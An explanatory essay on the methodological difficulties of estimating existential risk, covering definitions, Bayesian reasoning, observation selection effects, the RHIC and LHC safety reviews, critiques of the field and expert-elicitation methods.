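# Why human extinction is hard to study: missing evidence, observation selection, population ethics and psychology

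## Existential risk and what an ordinary risk estimate needs

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another disaster that would permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential for desirable development. Candidates include a very large asteroid impact, an all-out nuclear war, an engineered pathogen and the misuse of technologies that nobody has built yet. Research on these risks draws on natural science, statistics, psychology and moral philosophy. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) recall that scientists largely denied that any species could die out until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier (1769–1832) showed that certain bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Until the second half of the twentieth century, the slow running down of the universe was the only mechanism that scientists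 agreed could kill off humanity. A unified research field took shape only in the 2000s.

### What counts as existential

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people the harm reaches and whether they can recover from it. Among endurable harms, the theft of a car is personal, a recession in one country is local, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global. A death is a personal terminal harm, and a genocide is a local one. Bostrom called a risk "existential" if the harm would be both global and terminal, meaning that it would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

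Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, extended the scale of scope to include all or almost all future generations and added two words to the definition. Extinction now had to be "premature", so humanity would count as a success if it realised a good part of its potential before the universe grew too cold for life. The potential at stake had to be for "desirable" development, which makes the definition depend on a value judgement. Both versions use "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, so our descendants' evolving into a species other than *Homo sapiens* would not in itself be a catastrophe.

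Extinction is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, or a stable world regime might block further progress for good. Bostrom calls both outcomes permanent stagnation. Humanity might also reach the height of its technical powers and waste them, as in his example of a wealthy future populated by machines without conscious experience. Or it might use those powers well at first and later ruin its prospects. An observer could recognise extinction or stagnation from the facts alone, but would need a view of what a good future would have been to call a wasted or ruined one a catastrophe. According to Bostrom, most discussion up to 2013 dealt only with extinction.

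A global catastrophe from which people can recover falls outside the definition. Bostrom counted a world war with conventional weapons as recoverable, and even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade. *Calamity Theory*, a critical book on the field, objects in its opening chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, that this sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and leaves out mass suffering that stops short of extinction. Bostrom had written that calling a disaster endurable does not mean calling it acceptable, which answers part of the complaint, but it is still fair to ask whether the narrow category draws attention away from the wider one. The distinction is worth keeping for the study of evidence, because people can count wars and epidemics, compare them and learn from them, and nobody will do that with a final catastrophe. However, authors define existential risk differently. Beard and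 Torres distinguish three waves of research that differ partly in how they define the key terms, so two estimates of "existential risk" may not concern the same event.

Existential risks can also be divided by cause. Natural risks, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and gamma-ray bursts, are ones our ancestors also faced. Anthropogenic risks arise from human activity. Bostrom dates the first of these to 1945, when some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. He expects the great bulk of existential risk in the foreseeable future to be anthropogenic, much of it from advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence. Our species has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, which is some reason to think that they seldom kill everyone. There is no comparable record for anthropogenic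 risks.

### A risk estimate with plenty of data

Most risks that governments and insurers handle are very different from existential risks. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) keeps a census of fatal road crashes, with data back to 1975. It counted 39,254 deaths for 2024. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives a figure of 36,640 for 2025, or 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Multiplying that rate by 10,000 miles of driving gives a chance of about 0.00011, or 1 in 9,000, that somebody dies. This calculation doesn't require a theory of why cars crash. Crashes are so numerous that their individual oddities mostly cancel out, and between 2014 and 2025 the number of deaths never changed by more than 11 percent from one year to the next.

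The sample is also fair. The census includes every crash that involves a motor vehicle on a public road and kills someone within 30 days. Even the worst crashes are recorded, because they don't kill the people who keep the records. An analyst can also check whether the national figure suits a particular case. NHTSA's estimated rates for 2025 range from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so New Mexico's rate would suit a driver in Santa Fe better than the national average.

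For working purposes, everyone uses the 30-day rule to decide which deaths count as road deaths. To help officials weigh a safety measure against its cost, the US Department of Transportation sets a value for one "statistical life", meaning small reductions in risk that add up to one death avoided on average. The value was $14.2 million in 2025. People can dispute that figure (the department's value for 2012 was $9.1 million), but two analysts who adopt it will put the same value on the same reduction in deaths on a given road.

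Forecasters of traffic deaths can later check their estimates against the actual count. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities in 2024* (2025) projected 39,345 deaths for 2024. The count reported a year later was 91 lower, an error of about a quarter of one percent. The total for 2023 was also revised, from 40,901 in the first report to 41,025 in the second. Forecasters and the public would therefore discover a bad method within a year or two.

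The road estimate thus rests on many past events, a representative sample, an agreed measure of harm and correction by feedback.

### Credence, likelihood, Bayes' theorem and expected value

When there are too few events to estimate a risk by counting them, the analyst has to work out how strongly the little evidence available supports one hypothesis over another. Probability theory has a standard way to do this. In a made-up example, an old embankment protects a town from a river. The chance of a flood in any year is 1 percent if the embankment is sound and 10 percent if it has a hidden weakness, but nobody can look inside to check which is true.

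A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. Suppose the town's engineer, judging from other embankments of the same age, has a credence of 0.2 that this one is weak. Her credence that it is sound must then be 0.8, since it is either weak or sound. These numbers describe what she can reasonably believe given her evidence, so new evidence can change them even if the embankment stays the same. Bostrom treats the probability of an existential catastrophe as roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. This is why he can say that the atomic test of 1945 was an existential risk at the time, even though physicists now know that it could not have set the atmosphere on fire.

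A *likelihood* is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Suppose ten years pass without a flood. If the embankment is sound, the probability of this is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 0.904. If it is weak, the probability is 0.90 to the tenth power, or 0.349. Although "likelihood" means probability in everyday English, these two likelihoods alone do not tell the engineer how probable it is that the embankment is weak, and they need not add up to 1.

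*Bayes' theorem* turns likelihoods into new credences. For a hypothesis H and evidence E it reads:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The engineer multiplies her old credence in each hypothesis by its likelihood. This gives 0.2 × 0.349 = 0.0698 for the weak embankment and 0.8 × 0.904 = 0.7232 for the sound one. The sum of these products is P(E), the overall probability of ten dry years. Her new credence that the embankment is weak is 0.0698 / (0.0698 + 0.7232), or about 0.088, which is less than half her old credence. The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods. If ten dry years had been equally probable under both hypotheses, her credence would not have changed. Much of the dispute about humanity's own record of survival is about whether that record is uninformative in the same way.

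The *expected value* of a prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Given the engineer's new credences, the chance of a flood next year is 0.088 × 0.10 + 0.912 × 0.01, or about 0.018. If a flood would cost the town $50 million, the expected loss for the year is about $900,000. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $900 million has the same expected loss. Expected value thus lets people compare an unlikely disaster with a likely nuisance. When the disaster is extinction, the comparison depends heavily on how large a loss one takes extinction to be.

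All of this assumes that the engineer would have heard about a flood if there had been one. An *observation selection effect* is a bias or constraint on evidence that arises because someone must exist to observe it. If every flood destroyed the town it hit, along with its records and everyone who remembered it, an engineer who visited the surviving towns would hear of no floods. Bostrom concedes that a similar effect, called an "anthropic shadow," somewhat weakens the argument from humanity's long survival. We could not find a past catastrophe in our own record if it would have prevented our existence.

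### Bostrom's claim about method

Bostrom also addressed general readers in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2013), which he wrote for the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where he then worked. He accepts the complaint that people have often predicted the end of the world and been wrong, and adds that forecasts made in a scientific manner can be wrong too. He cites forecasts from the early 1970s by the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome, a think tank, as possible examples of overconfidence. More generally, he argues that nobody can assess how likely many of the biggest risks are by "strict and narrow scientific methods", because there is no rigorously scientific way to predict how people will use technological capabilities they do not yet have.

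The same page contrasts these risks with the risk from asteroids, where the usual methods work. Scientists can study craters from past impacts, observe objects now in the sky, and use a damage model to estimate the consequences of an impact of a given size. A technology that does not yet exist has no record of past disasters to study. Researchers can calculate what the laws of physics would allow it to do, examine which safeguards are feasible, and think through the strategic setting in which somebody would deploy it. This work is disciplined, but it does not produce a frequency estimate.

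Bostrom warned against inferring from the claim that powerful future technologies pose no risk, and against attending only to the smaller risks that are easy to quantify. He repeated the warning in the 2013 article, where he also worried that new research money would go to relatively minor risks because some established discipline already had methods for studying them.

The difficulty of quantifying a risk does not show whether it is large or small, so researchers should not treat an unquantified risk as zero. Bostrom was similarly cautious about existing estimates. He described a total existential risk of 10 to 20 percent in this century as fairly typical of the estimates given by people who had examined the question, but said that these figures rely heavily on subjective judgement and that the most reasonable estimate might be substantially higher or lower.

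The obstacles Bostrom listed in 2013 (the lack of ready-made methods, unresolved questions about observation selection and population ethics, and the psychology of thinking about the end of humanity) correspond closely to what the road estimate relies on. That estimate uses many past events, but no existential catastrophe has ever occurred, so any probability has to come from indirect evidence, models or expert judgement. The available evidence may not be a representative sample, because only a world in which observers survived has anybody to study its past. There is no agreed measure of harm, because philosophers have reached no consensus on what is lost when people who might have lived never do. Feedback cannot correct the estimate, because nobody would be left to learn from the error, and this is also where the psychological difficulty begins. Bostrom observed in 2002 that human attitudes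 to danger were shaped by trial and error with wild animals, poisonous foods, epidemics and car accidents, all of which left survivors who could do better the next time.

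## Why frequencies, experiments and models do not settle the largest risks

Analysts study ordinary hazards by counting past events, running experiments, extrapolating from smaller disasters, tracing how the parts of a system could fail, and modeling how a disaster would unfold. There are no past human extinctions to count, but the other methods help with existential risks up to a point.

### Where the standard methods stop

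Analysts have no human extinctions to count, so they can count years of survival instead, but a short record is weak evidence about a new danger. Suppose a danger that began in 1945 had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing everyone. Humanity would have had about a 92 percent chance of surviving the next 80 years. If the annual risk were one in a million, the chance of survival would have been above 99.99 percent. Someone who gave each of these two risk levels a 50 percent probability in 1945 should therefore have lowered the probability of the higher one only to 48 percent by 2025, even before allowing for observation selection effects.

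When past cases are few, scientists can often run experiments instead, as when a biologist breeds fruit flies and varies one condition at a time. Nobody can run such experiments on human extinction, and sometimes the only decisive test is the dangerous act itself. The physicists who feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere found good theoretical reasons to think that it could not, but only an explosion could have tested this directly. Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, recounts that they still wanted further work, partly because their argument lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

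Small disasters are more common than large ones, so an analyst can fit a curve to their frequency and extend it to larger ones. Suppose one epidemic a century kills at least ten million people, and each tenfold rise in deaths is ten times rarer. An epidemic that killed all eight billion people would then occur about once in 80,000 years. If each tenfold rise were only five times rarer, it would occur about once in 11,000 years, and a historian with a few centuries of records could hardly tell the two curves apart. Both figures also assume that the largest epidemics work like the small ones. A disease that never reached some remote islands would not cause extinction however many people it killed elsewhere, while a collapse of farming might kill people whom the disease had spared. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommends a more modest use of small disasters.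 If a theory of a risk also predicts how often lesser accidents should happen, researchers can check that prediction against the record.

Engineers often study an accident they have never seen by drawing a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. If a pump and its backup each fail on one day in a thousand, independently, both will fail on one day in a million. But if a flood disables both on one day in 10,000, losing both is about a hundred times more likely. The method therefore needs failure rates for the parts and a full list of the ways they can fail together. For an engineered pathogen, the tree would have to include a person's decision to make one, a laboratory's failure to notice and a health system's failure to contain the outbreak. These events have no stable rates, and an attacker who learns which safeguards work will look for a way around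 them.

A physical or ecological model can start from known laws and does not need a past disaster of the same kind. But human extinction would involve many systems at once. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, the philosopher Adrian Currie calls a system "wild" if outside shocks keep disturbing it and its parts affect one another so strongly that researchers cannot work out what each does alone. His example is an extreme solar flare, which he expects would knock out all satellites and temporarily remove the ozone layer. Physicists can model the flare, but the death toll would depend on how trade, transport, medicine and politics each held up while the others were failing.

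### Asteroids and engineered pandemics

The methods work best for asteroids, because crater counts and sky surveys give usable rates. Astronomers can also measure a new object's position and speed and use the theory of gravity to calculate whether it will hit Earth. Ord and colleagues cite an expert estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large impact. People can argue about the exact figure, but they know which observations would improve it. However, the estimate covers only the impact, and the number of people who would die afterwards depends on food stocks and governments as well as the asteroid's size.

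The risk of an engineered pandemic depends on decisions that people have not yet made, including what biologists choose to investigate, who gets access to the results, whether anybody tries to cause mass death, and how governments respond. A published estimate could itself change the risk, by persuading a government to tighten its controls or by giving an attacker an idea, whereas an asteroid's path does not depend on what anyone believes about it. Natural epidemics provide useful data on how diseases spread, but they do not show how often someone will try to design a worse one.

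When a technology does not exist yet, researchers may not know which events to assign probabilities to. Currie distinguishes uncertainty about the probability of a known hazard from ignorance of what the hazards are. More data of the usual kind reduces the uncertainty, but nobody can collect data on a hazard until someone has thought of it.

### The probability that the argument is wrong

Sometimes a careful team does produce a very low probability of catastrophe. Ord and colleagues argue that readers should not simply adopt it. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the proposition that the team's argument is sound. The team has estimated P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Everyone else wants to know P(X), which the rules of probability give as:

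P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The last product, the error term, is the probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. Suppose the team's figure is one in a billion. Suppose also that one in a thousand arguments that look this solid has a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The error term is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The rest of the sum adds just under one in a billion, so almost all of the risk comes from the possible flaw, and the total is about a thousand times the team's figure.

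The answer depends heavily on P(X given not A), which is usually the hardest number to estimate. If it were one in ten, the total would be about one in 10,000. If it were one in a million, the total would be about two in a billion, with half of that coming from the error term. The team's own figure makes up most of the total only if P(X given not A) is lower still. Even if a team calls a catastrophe impossible, the error term remains, because the claim means only that P(X given A) is zero.

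To find out how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues looked at errors in published science. One study of biomedical papers found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000, but estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another found flaws in about 11 percent of the statistical results it sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Neither figure transfers directly to a safety report in physics, because many flawed papers are never retracted and many of the statistical flaws were rounding or copying slips that may not affect a paper's conclusion. But the figures make it hard to believe that any argument has only a one-in-a-billion chance of error.

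A flaw can lie in the background theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, far too young, because physics did not yet include radioactive decay. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If T, M and C mean that the theory, the model and the calculation are each good enough, the probability that the argument is sound is:

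P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C)

An analyst may find these three probabilities easier to judge than P(A) as a whole.

Doubts about an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion will usually raise the estimate, because there is almost no room below that figure and nearly any other value is higher. For middling probabilities, doubts could just as well lower the estimate as raise it, and the correction is small anyway. It might turn 10 percent into 10.001 percent. Ord and colleagues also apply the reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the original estimate of one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10 percent chance that the right figure is one in a million still raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

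The formula matters when someone has described a mechanism by which an action could cause disaster, as physicists had done for particle colliders. It is not a reason to avoid every action that nobody can prove harmless, such as dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues argue that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two possibilities cancel out.

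### The collider safety reviews

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States collides heavy nuclei at close to the speed of light. Before it began operating, physicists considered whether it could produce a dangerous "strangelet", a small lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. Under certain assumptions, a strangelet would convert the nuclei it touched into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth.

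Four physicists reviewed the danger for the laboratory in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They argued from theory that a strangelet small enough for the collider to make would be too unstable to be dangerous. They also noted that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions on the surface of the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also found RHIC safe. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) suggests that CERN stood to gain from a delay at Brookhaven, which makes this finding a little more credible, although CERN was planning heavy-ion collisions of its own.

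Kent accepted that the theoretical arguments might be sufficient reassurance, but he objected to relying on the cosmic-ray evidence alone. The CERN group had calculated that the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and had said that the machine could therefore run safely for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that over so long a period, the same bound allows a high probability of destroying the Earth. Even the ten-year bound, multiplied by the world's population at the time, allows 120 expected deaths. The Brookhaven panel had at first described bounds as weak as one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". It removed the phrase after Kent objected, but as far as he knew, the laboratory never sought fresh authorisation on the basis of the revised paper. He also stressed that these numbers were upper bounds, and that the evidence did not show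 the risk was anywhere near them.

Ord and colleagues examined the CERN group's calculation and counted about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be about 0.3 percent, far larger than the risk the calculation was meant to bound. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument from the Earth's survival. It had ignored an observation selection effect, since observers on a planet that had survived by luck would have much the same evidence. After correcting for this, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the CERN group's bound.

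CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which reaches higher energies, raised the same worry about microscopic black holes. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays striking the Earth had already repeated the LHC's planned programme about 100,000 times. However, cosmic rays would produce black holes that fly off at high speed, while some of those from a collider could be slow enough to stay. The safety case therefore needed more than a count of collisions, and it had several layers:

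- Tiny black holes should evaporate almost at once by Hawking radiation. Physicists widely accept this theory, but no experiment has been sensitive enough to detect the radiation.
- If they did not evaporate, most would have an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays produce, and billions would have built up inside them with no visible effect.
- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to harm the Earth for billions of years, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

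Ord and colleagues regard this layering of arguments as the right response, because each argument covers part of the risk that the others are flawed. If three independent arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion. Real arguments usually share some assumptions, which makes a joint failure more likely. In this case, however, one connection between the arguments makes a joint failure less likely. According to Ellis and colleagues, black holes would lose their charge through a process that rests on principles very similar to those behind Hawking radiation. If black holes did not evaporate, they would probably keep their charge as well, and the evidence from the Earth and the Sun would apply.

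P(X given not A) may also be very small. Most mistakes in a safety argument do not make the machine dangerous, and the error that Tegmark and Bostrom found is an example. A strangelet disaster would require at least five things: strange matter must be stable, small negatively charged lumps of it must be possible, the collider must be able to make them, they must survive being slowed down, and they must then keep absorbing nuclei. Kent notes that physicists generally found the theoretical case against the first three convincing.

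With a world population of 6.5 billion and a one-in-10,000 chance that the LHC argument was flawed, the probability of catastrophe if it was flawed, P(X given not A), would have to be below 0.15 percent to keep the expected number of deaths under 1,000. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to claim this without a substantive argument. The list of unlikely conditions seems to be such an argument, at least for strangelets. But 1,000 expected deaths is a generous limit for a physics experiment. A limit of one death would require that probability to be below about one in 650,000, and it is much harder to be confident of that.

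Extremely small probability estimates deserve particular suspicion. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. If only one argument in a billion of this quality is flawed, and a flaw would bring only a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the possibility of error alone contributes a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰. A reasonable person therefore cannot assign the disaster a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, even if a theory implies that figure.

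Normal scientific practice is not designed for this much caution. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* points out that researchers usually dismiss an idea with a 1 percent chance of being right, whereas even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe. The paper recommends that one group argue for safety while another tries to refute the argument, and Ord and colleagues make a similar proposal. Collider physicists at least had well-tested theories and evidence from similar collisions that occur naturally in space, but most anthropogenic risks have no comparable theories or natural evidence.

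### Hazards taken one at a time

The collider debate concerned one machine and one kind of event. In *Democratising Risk*, first circulated in 2021, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that existential risk research wrongly treats most of its subject this way. They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they trace to Bostrom and find in much of the later literature. They say it combines the hope that humans will give rise to enhanced "posthuman" beings, the moral theory that people should maximise total well-being, and the view that effects on the very distant future should often decide what to do now.

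Cremer and Kemp first object that the standard definitions of existential risk mix values with facts. By Bostrom's definition, an equitable society that lasted for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Toby Ord has since defined existential risk in terms of the loss of humanity's "longterm potential", and suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then reflect on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that no one can identify the threats to this potential before it is defined. The vagueness also affects how estimates are reported. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years covers more than extinction, but they complain that the media repeatedly report it as the chance that humanity will die out.

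Cremer and Kemp also consider the usual categories arbitrary. Researchers separate existential risks from other global catastrophes, and direct risks from mere "risk factors" that make them worse. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone understands society well enough to draw these lines, given that economists struggle to forecast national income a year ahead. They warn that a field "will end up writing science fiction" if it counts a hazard as existential only when someone can describe how it would kill everybody. A speculative technology may then rank above climate change because the story about it seems more complete.

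Their main objection to the method is that it equates a risk with a hazard. In climate science and disaster research, risk also depends on who is exposed, how vulnerable they are and what harm the response might do. A moderate volcanic eruption can be catastrophic if it disables infrastructure on which many countries rely. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might be harmless in itself, but if a war stopped the spraying for a long time, temperatures would rise quickly. A list of separate hazards can miss such cases. If humanity could survive a nuclear war or a worldwide crop failure, but not both together, an analyst who assesses them separately will put the extinction risk from each at zero and miss the risk from the combination.

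Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to ask how much a given process would raise the overall chance of extinction in a particular state of the world. They propose separating the science of catastrophe and extinction from ethical questions about extinction and what makes a good society. They also want researchers to state their assumptions and learn from other fields that study risk, and citizens' assemblies to judge the researchers' policy recommendations. In a published letter on their article *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues likewise call for deliberative democratic methods in assessing catastrophic climate risks.

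Defenders of the established approach answer that its priorities do not depend on a techno-utopian morality. They argue that anyone who thinks much of what matters lies in the future, and that people today have a duty to protect it, will reach similar conclusions. They concede that the division between direct and indirect risks is crude, since most hazards can do harm in several ways. But they think people disagree about the probabilities mainly because they expect the world to develop differently, so better definitions would resolve little of the disagreement. Ord also tried to include disasters that make other disasters more likely, through his concept of "risk factors".

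The critique is strongest on interactions, because defenders can hardly deny that two survivable shocks might be fatal together. It is less clear that a systemic assessment would be more accurate, as Cremer and Kemp expect, and they do not carry one out for human extinction. Such an assessment would have more steps than a study of one hazard, and each extra step could be wrong. They also cite models in which diverse groups solve problems better than uniform ones, but the quality of a solution can be measured in those models, and extinction forecasts have no comparable test. Their proposal to separate facts from values needs no new method, because people who disagree about which futures are worth having can still agree on what counts as human extinction.

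### Scientific incentives

Cremer and Kemp worry that speculation has too much influence on the field's priorities, whereas Currie thinks that science as a whole encourages too little of it. He borrows a distinction from research on learning between "cold" searches, which examine possibilities close to what people already believe, and "hot" searches, which jump to distant ones. His example of a science becoming hotter is the study of dinosaurs. Palaeontologists had sorted dinosaurs into bird-hipped and lizard-hipped groups for over a century when a 2017 analysis drew the family tree differently. The analysis did not settle the matter, but it allowed researchers to pursue hypotheses that the old division had excluded.

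Currie argues, following the philosopher Kyle Stanford, that modern science rewards cold searches. Scientists need their peers' approval to get funding and publish. Funders want projects with clear goals and likely results, and the head of a large laboratory who pursues a strange idea also risks the careers of junior staff. Currie cites a report in *Nature* that only 3 or 4 percent of British doctoral students will get a permanent university post, which gives young researchers good reason to avoid risky projects. Work that crosses disciplines often ends up in less prestigious journals. A scientist who even considers a disreputable idea may lose standing, and one who warns that a new technology is dangerous may scare away the field's funders.

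Currie allows that cold searches may be the best strategy in most fields, but he argues that existential risks need hot searches because these risks are unprecedented, involve wild systems and may include hazards that nobody has thought of. He describes his case as informal and his list of causes as speculative, and he does not measure how much research the incentives prevent. His definition of creativity also does not distinguish an inspired leap from a random one, which matters given Cremer and Kemp's complaint. Currie's position is compatible with theirs if researchers search widely for possible hazards but demand better evidence before ranking them.

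Currie's model for such work is the study of the distant past. Palaeontologists and archaeologists also deal with unique events and poor evidence, and they make progress by telling detailed stories, drawing partial analogies and combining many kinds of data. The comparison is limited because a new fossil can refute a story about the Triassic, while a future catastrophe has left no traces to find. But some stories about the future have implications that researchers can check now, such as whether a pathogen could survive in the air or whether a country's food stocks would last a year. As first steps towards better incentives, Currie mentions US National Science Foundation grants for exploratory research and the journal *PLOS ONE*'s policy of publishing any methodologically sound result.

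He also compares the field to conservation biology, whose practitioners may have to give advice before they are comfortable with the evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on the risks of artificial intelligence, makes the same point about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch without large statistical trials to rely on. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with imprecise, contested probabilities that come from experts' qualitative judgement.

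## Expert judgement and forecasting as substitutes for data

When researchers lack data and models, they ask people for their opinions. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 66 sources that put a probability on human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a comparable disaster. Of these, 45 percent, including every source on artificial intelligence (AI), relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument.

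### How researchers turn opinions into numbers

Often a single author states a number for the risk. The astronomer Martin Rees did this in a book warning about the coming century, and the economist Nicholas Stern did it to decide how heavily to discount future benefits. The author may have considered a lot of evidence carefully, but readers cannot see how it led to the number. Authors could split the risk into separate threats and estimate each one, or state how much each piece of evidence should change a reader's estimate. Beard and colleagues found nobody in the field who had done either well. Most people can learn to judge their own uncertainty reliably in a few hours of training with free tools, but few of the people who made these estimates mentioned having had such training.

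A survey pools many opinions, usually by taking the median. Individual errors tend to cancel out if people judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Shared errors do not cancel out, and organisers often run these surveys at conferences, where the experts have been listening to one another. The median can also hide extreme disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 percent, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

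Multiplying experts' median probabilities can give a different result from taking the median of their overall estimates. Suppose three experts put the chance that somebody builds a dangerous technology at 90, 50 and 10 percent, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 10, 50 and 90 percent, respectively. Both medians are 50 percent, and multiplying them gives 25 percent. But the experts' own overall estimates are 9, 25 and 9 percent, so the median estimate is 9 percent.

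Some organisers of expert surveys weight each expert's opinion by how well that expert answers questions with known answers, a method developed by the statistician Roger Cooke. In several studies it has outperformed simple averaging, but there are no past cases of human extinction to use as test questions.

Others try to improve the judgements themselves. In the Delphi technique, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions separately. A facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, asks the outliers to justify themselves, and lets everyone revise their answers over one or more further rounds. A newer method called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) lets participants argue directly and then submit final estimates anonymously, without having to agree. These methods can still go wrong if the organiser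 picks a one-sided panel, if members give in to avoid conflict, or if discussion polarises them.

In unpublished interviews with David Manheim, specialists in infectious disease disputed that a natural disease could ever kill a billion people. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it could not, and then what properties such a disease would need. By the end, only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always be enough. This structured questioning brought out reasons that a survey would have missed, but an interviewer who presses this hard may also push people towards the answer he expects.

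In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price reflects traders' estimate of its probability. The forecasting platform Metaculus, where users stake credits instead of money, has a question on human extinction by 2100. It warns that this question cannot pay out and asks users to take part "in good faith". Beard and colleagues suggest markets on near misses instead, such as a large asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit. They also mention a proposal for a market in survival shelter places, which would still be valuable in a disaster that made money worthless.

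They rated each method informally for rigour, its handling of uncertainty, how accessible it is to small research groups, and its usefulness for policy:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One author's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi, IDEA and similar | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
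| Prediction market | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

### Weak estimates and Baum's reply

Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured methods such as Delphi, but they are more troubled that researchers keep citing poorly made estimates when better ones are available. One widely cited figure for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic. Two research teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic starting in a laboratory, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Quoting only one of those answers gives a very misleading impression of what is known.

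Beard and colleagues attribute this partly to concern for reputation. An author who admits uncertainty looks less credible, and one who explains the reasoning gives critics something to attack. People also reuse estimates for purposes other than the original one. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, point out that a rough figure may be good enough to rank two dangers or to get several groups working together, but not to calculate costs and benefits. One study gave a 90 percent confidence range of 0.001 to 7 percent for the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Officials may replace such a range with its midpoint, or ignore it because it is so wide, even though an upper end of 7 percent is itself a reason to pay attention.

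Seth Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, broadly welcomed the review and added that an estimate has to cover both the chance of the initial event and the chance that its effects pass the threshold for an existential catastrophe. If a nuclear war had a 10 percent chance of happening and a 1 percent chance of then ending civilisation, the risk would be one in a thousand, and expertise on what starts wars would help estimate only the first probability. Baum also noted that the methods rated highest for quality were the hardest to use, so better estimates will generally take more work. He questioned whether analysts always need a number, because a measure that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and because decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure.

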